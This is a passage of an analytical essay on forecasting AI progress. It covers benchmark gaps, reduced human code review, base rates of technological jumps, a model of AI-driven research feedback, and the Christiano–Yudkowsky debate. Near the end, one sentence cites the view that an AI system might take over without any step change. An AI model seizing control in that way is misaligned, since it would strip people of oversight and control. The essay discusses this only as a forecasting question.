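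The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference is therefore not progress over time. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models, but a user who can choose the software may care more about the higher one.

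### More code, fewer extra releases

Test scores also do not show how much more people produce. Software offers the best evidence, since developers started using AI early and their tools record most of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company with a mandate to double output. It counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually check before they are added. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before.

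The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If the 1.8-fold increase applied to the whole company, about five times as many pull requests now go through without human review. Checking had become a bottleneck, and the company got around it mainly by having people check a smaller share of the work.

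There is no clear sign that quality collapsed. Each developer made 1.4 times as many changes that reversed earlier ones, a smaller rise than in total changes, though this figure would miss problems that take more than a few months to appear. After adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI took about 22 per cent longer from start to finish than others by the same developer in the same month, perhaps because they were more complex in ways the data don't capture.

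A pull request is also only an intermediate product, like a rough watch movement before finishing. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The bottleneck formula would give this result if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and nothing else became faster. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which suggests that use did not grow as much as releases.

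Epoch also found a gap between benchmark scores and usable output when it tested models on its own office work. In November 2026 it gave six models tasks that its staff do. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

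## Whether manufacturing history is a guide to AI

AI prices have fallen several times as fast as the price of Ford's cars, but the record for AI covers only a few years. Forecasters who want to look further ahead often argue from precedent. They reason that AI is much like the older technologies historians have studied, and that since those seldom jumped far ahead of their trends, AI probably won't either.

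Manufacturing history is a sensible place to start, but the same surveys can support a chance of a jump anywhere from 0.2 per cent to more than 40 per cent over a decade, depending on how a forecaster counts. Even if a jump is unlikely, progress could still be very fast, or machines could replace workers suddenly.

### The argument from precedent

When AI Impacts published its version of the argument in February 2018, it wrote that jumps of more than ten years were rare and that it had verified about five. Its finished survey found 63 events that caused such a jump. This does not prove that jumps are common, because the survey deliberately looked for them, but AI Impacts called them rare before it had most of the evidence. The survey had almost no cost data, so for costs the second premise depends mostly on Farmer and Lafond's 53 records.

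The other premise, that AI resembles the technologies studied, has a little direct support. AI Impacts included two AI trends in its survey and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate in either. The trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which the program AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. The contest had only two years of results before AlexNet, so the earlier trend was hardly established.

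The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because a jump counts only relative to the earlier trend. A reader of Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined that the US government had secretly spent about $1 trillion on an AI project, when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. The computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing so quickly that even this 10,000-fold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. At the more recent estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year, it would be about six years ahead. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump to count, even though the project would be one of the largest in history.

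Another reader thought the distinction was useless, since anyone who digs through enough archives can make a development look continuous. He suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for people outside the field, such as the Aztecs when large European ships arrived. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases this way. For example, he counted radar as a jump, although engineers improved it gradually over many versions during the Second World War. That answers the objection to his count, but the reader's question is still more useful for people who have to prepare for AI without working on it.

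### What the base rate comes to

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear discontinuities per trend per year. If the chance is the same every year, then over a decade it is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 = 1.0%

Sempere's figures need one more step. For 11 of his technologies, he measured the time from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to the first big jump. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance a year. But this applies only to technologies that jump at some point, which he put at 8 to 24 per cent of the total:

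0.08 × (1 − 0.99^10) = 0.8%

0.24 × (1 − 0.99^10) = 2.3%

The two surveys therefore seem to give similar rates, about 1 or 2 per cent a decade. This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because Sempere's lower share relies on AI Impacts' results and his yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date. When he included printing and counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years.

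Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Method | Rate | Chance over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years of all trends pooled | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average trend | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| Sempere, any technology | 1% a year for the 8–24% that ever jump | 0.8–2.3% |
| Sempere, adjusted for AI | 2% a year, with a 30% chance that AI ever jumps | 5% |
| AI Impacts, per new data point | 1.4% per data point, assuming four a year | 43% |

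The last row uses the same survey as the first two. In AI Impacts' data, 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, clear discontinuities. Many of the trends surveyed went decades between data points, while AI companies may set several records in a year. The rate per data point is the better guide if jumps come with new designs, and the rate per year is better if they depend on slower changes in science and the economy. The surveys cannot show which is right. However, 43 per cent is probably too high, since frequent records tend to be small improvements.

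The chance of a jump also depends on how many abilities a forecaster considers. If each of 20 abilities has an independent 1 per cent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 18 per cent. But many people want to know about a jump at one particular moment, when AI first matches human abilities in general, and that is less likely than a jump at some point in AI's history.

This kind of calculation cannot settle which technologies AI should be grouped with. AI Impacts' trends in product performance seem closer to what matters about AI than its trends in product features do, and none of the six performance trends jumped by a century's worth of progress. But even if those six were a random sample, finding no such jumps would be compatible with up to 39 per cent of all product-performance trends having one.

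The base rates do not limit steady progress either. If the price of achieving a given test score kept falling by 92 per cent a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, it would fall by a factor of about 300,000 in five years without any discontinuity.

Sempere raised his own estimate for AI partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), ten times as many as a Microsoft model from a few months earlier. Other readers replied that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between size and performance, and that OpenAI had simply spent more. Sempere called his adjustment unprincipled and noted that such estimates might apply only while people do the research.

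### Cheap copies and uneven skills

Software is much cheaper to copy than a bottle-making machine. Once a company has built an AI system that can do a job, it can run thousands of copies, so the amount of useful thinking in the world might jump almost overnight.

AI Impacts replies that nearly every product is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can therefore magnify a jump that has already happened, but it is unlikely to cause one. This argument seems right as long as each AI system is only a little better than the last. It is less reassuring about jobs, because the previous system may have fallen just short of what an employer needed.

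A related argument is that a machine must reach a minimum standard in every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. The first self-driving cars safe enough for general use might be much better than drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when the cars become common. AI Impacts objects that this argument should apply whenever one process replaces another, but large jumps are rare. Companies also seldom have to replace a person all at once. In the shoe factory of the 1890s, steam powered 80 tasks while people did the other 93.

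Some new technologies start at a high level on a measure that did not exist before. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and no one had built a series of narrower ones first. Advanced AI might similarly start with an entirely new and powerful ability. But if that ability mattered, it should also produce a jump in something people already measure, such as the profit a company can make from given resources. AI Impacts knew of no important exception, though it had not searched for one.

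### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, whereas a better nail machine does not design the next one, so AI progress could speed itself up in a way that manufacturing progress did not. AI Impacts found this argument unconvincing in 2018 because positive feedback is common and rarely becomes dominant. It said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its view.

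Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built such a model. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same. The loop has three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI.
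3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than one:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1, so tripling research effort triples efficiency. For the second, they estimate 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of efficiency on a logarithmic scale, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The product exceeds one if each point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. At exactly that threshold, a tripling of efficiency would lead to another tripling, and so on.

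Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, when its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. Sixteen increases of 9 per cent compound to a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too optimistic. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, and even the upper figure would mean only about 4 per cent a point.

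Feedback can be important without reaching the threshold. At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6. In a simple version of the model with constant strengths, the long-run rate of progress is:

rate with feedback = rate without feedback ÷ (1 − product)

Progress would thus eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as growth in researchers and computers alone would make it. This large speedup would last only as long as those inputs kept growing.

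The threshold itself is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Repeating their calculation with each of these, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives the following thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per capability point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 42% |
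| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough for a runaway acceleration. The 9 per cent is also an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. On this model, a runaway acceleration therefore seems unlikely at present but is far from ruled out.

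It would be hard to see when AI progress starts to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold for self-amplification even if no single company does. The faster rise in Epoch's index since 2024 is consistent with strong feedback, but it could also be the result of more spending.

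An acceleration might also be short, because the parts of training that AI cannot improve would become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with finding fundamentally new designs. AI could then become extremely good at improving AI and mathematics while the wider economy changed little.

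Researchers also need computers for experiments. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand extra AI researchers would achieve less if they had to share the same computers. Attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental computing have been inconclusive.

### Labour as the new land

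The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for the other side of the argument. In 2025 the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson published a model of the British economy that uses centuries of data on wages, population, rents and capital. Before 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because fewer people then shared the scarce land. Productivity grew slowly from 1600, and then wages rose more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the 200 years before.

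Population and capital both grew quickly after 1750, which should have raised land rents, but rents hardly rose. The most likely explanation is that the economy had come to depend less on land. Horses need pasture and firewood needs forest, but a coal mine takes up little space. Steam engines let manufacturers use coal for work that had previously required land.

Labour is now the hardest input to increase. If AI and robots could replace it as coal replaced pasture and forest, output could grow much faster even without further inventions, as it does in Binder's model. On this view, the histories of nails and watches are the wrong comparison because making them always required workers.

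The argument implies that workers' share of income should fall as machines take over from labour, but it has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has a much wider variety of uses than land. A more specific test would be to measure the share of human labour in producing AI, including in chip-making, construction and power generation. There do not seem to be any serious estimates of that share or of how it is changing.

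Even if the British case is a favourable precedent, the change took decades and followed two centuries of slower growth. Britain is also a single case, so it can show that replacing a scarce input may transform growth, but not how often or how quickly this happens.

### Where AI resembles earlier technologies

Several patterns from manufacturing have already appeared in AI. Checking has become a bottleneck in programming, much as finishing was for Japy's watch movements. American plants that adopted AI often lost productivity at first, as many French cotton mills did. AI has also met political resistance, and opponents of data centres have been more effective than the craftsmen who broke Ingold's windows. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

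Rick Korzekwa, one of the researchers behind AI Impacts' survey, noticed some patterns in how major advances such as flight, lasers and penicillin came about. The first version was usually terrible. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic barely succeeded, and the first laser had little practical use. Steam engines began as pumps for coal mines and took about a century to become good enough for locomotives. Progress was often unusually fast before the first version, and often sped up after it. Experts tended to disagree about which approach would work until one did.

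If AI follows this pattern, people will have years of experience with flawed systems before very powerful ones arrive. Korzekwa had not tested the patterns rigorously, and he drew most of his cases from the survey of suspected jumps. He also found an important exception in the first nuclear weapons, which were devastating immediately, partly because the material for them was too scarce to use on a crude test device. Critics of this explanation argue that physics alone ruled out a small, harmless version.

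AI research looks more like the laser than the bomb in this respect, because companies can train small models cheaply and learn from their failures. That could change if some ability appeared only in the largest models, which cost too much to build many times.

### Engines, horses and chess

A technology can improve steadily and still replace its competitor suddenly. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrated this with engines and horses in an essay quoted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025). By his account, the first steam engines appeared around 1700, and engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for the next 200 years. For the first 120 years, this had no visible effect on horses. Between 1930 and 1950, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

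If Jones's figures are right, engines improved by 20 per cent a decade, or 1.8 per cent a year, which is about as fast as nails became cheaper. The number of horses later fell by 11 per cent a year, six times as fast. But his account is simplified. It leaves out the century between 1820 and 1930, and the machines that finally replaced horses were cars and tractors, not better versions of the early steam engine.

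His second example is easier to check. According to the passage in *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), chess computers gained 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 per cent. The Elo formula gives the share of points a player should expect, with a draw counting as half:

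expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

At a steady 50 points a year, the human's results would look like this:

| Time | Human's lead | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before equality | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 years before | 500 | 95% |
| 5 years before | 250 | 81% |
| Equality | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | −250 | 19% |
| 10 years after | −500 | 5% |

Going from 90 to 10 per cent takes a change of 763 points, or about 15 years at this rate, so Jones's figure of ten years is somewhat too short. The general point still holds, because human wins fall only from 99 to 81 per cent between 15 and 5 years before equality, and then most of the change comes within a decade. According to *step changes from steady progress*, people see the flat part of the curve and assume that they have a wide margin left. AI Impacts found no jump in chess equal to ten years of progress, so the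 reversal was sudden without such a jump in the underlying trend.

Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on its cost as well as its ability. Suppose a machine becomes worthwhile for the keenest buyers when it costs $1.20 for a day's work, and for the most reluctant when it costs 80 cents. If the price falls by 2 per cent a year, the switch takes 20 years. If it falls by 40 per cent a year, as Zhu estimated for AI at a given capability, the switch takes less than ten months. Both figures assume that buyers switch as soon as the machine is worthwhile for them, which factory owners with working steam engines did not do.

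Jones also says that he used to answer many of his colleagues' technical questions at Anthropic, and that Claude overtook him within about six months. Claude now answers 30,000 questions a month. Some are probably questions nobody would have bothered a colleague with, so the figure does not measure how much human work Claude replaced.

Unlike a horse, a worker whose main task disappears can often do another one, as the office workers do in Davidson and Hadshar's forecast. Workers can also vote, and they buy much of what the economy produces.

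### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the same cases

Paul Christiano, who expects fast but continuous progress, has debated the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for years about how abruptly AI will transform the world. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* summarises Christiano's view that AI raises economic output and speeds up AI research, so the world economy doubles in shorter and shorter periods. One test of his view is whether the economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year.

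Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of AI that improves itself, doesn't expect such a clear warning in the economic figures. He thinks general intelligence may be different in kind from what current systems do, and that finding it could change everything before the economy has time to adjust. He often cites human evolution, because human brains are not very different from those of other apes, yet only humans built cities and rockets.

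AI Impacts doubts that the comparison with apes shows a jump. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science, so nothing had pushed earlier apes to do well at what humans excel at. But AI companies are already trying to make their systems good at those things. Humans may also have succeeded more because language let them pool their knowledge than because their individual brains were better.

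In the discussion of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that someone who projected the progress of horse-breeding would not have predicted the car. Cars replaced horses even though breeders had made horses considerably faster. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes a slower one, but he said the new method usually starts out worse, and there were many bad cars long before there were good ones. His opponents replied that the bad cars made the shock bigger because they gave people in the horse trade no reason to worry.

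Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on most of the facts here. The arrival of cars was gradual for an engineer who followed the early models but sudden for a stable owner. They disagree about whether enough people will notice the early versions of powerful AI and invest in them. If enough people do, the technology will spread and affect the economy before it becomes overwhelming. Investment in AI is already enormous, which favours Christiano's view. The small effect on measured output so far is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, though it would also be expected of a technology that firms have only begun to use.

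Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of progress on problems people care about. In AI Impacts' survey, large, clear discontinuities accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend. The sample should contain too many jumps, which would raise that figure, so the result fits his view fairly well. The survey has little bearing on Yudkowsky's claim that a single exceptional advance could matter more than all the others, because an average over ordinary technologies would not reveal such an advance.

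Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that a small group or an AI system might take over even without a step change in anything, although she thought this less likely.

### Which forecasts the record can inform

Historical records are most useful for forecasting costs, because researchers have tested their methods on dozens of products. The main difficulty is that AI has only a few years of price data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a five-year forecast based on three yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.4 if AI prices were as volatile as transistor prices. They are probably more volatile, since products that improve faster usually improve less evenly. A forecaster could still say with some confidence that a given AI ability will be much cheaper in five years.

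Manufacturing history is less useful for forecasting AI capabilities. The surveys give a reason to doubt any particular prediction of a sudden leap, but their figure of 1 or 2 per cent a decade is too fragile to use as a probability. They also can't be used to predict which ability AI will acquire next or whether the pace since 2024 will last. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research would be more informative. AI companies could publish many of these, such as how much of their research budget they spend on using AI and how much of the research work it does.

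The factory histories are probably a better guide to deployment than the surveys. Electric motors and cotton machinery both show that firms may need years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. AI can spread faster in uses that need no new buildings, such as answering questions at Anthropic. Forecasts should therefore allow more time for a steelworks or a hospital than for a software company.

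Economic growth is the hardest case, because the Industrial Revolution is the only well-documented example of the kind of change that transformative AI would bring. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Mill owners in 1780 might have given similar answers about steam, so the survey is a reasonable guide to the next few years but a poor one to the next few decades.
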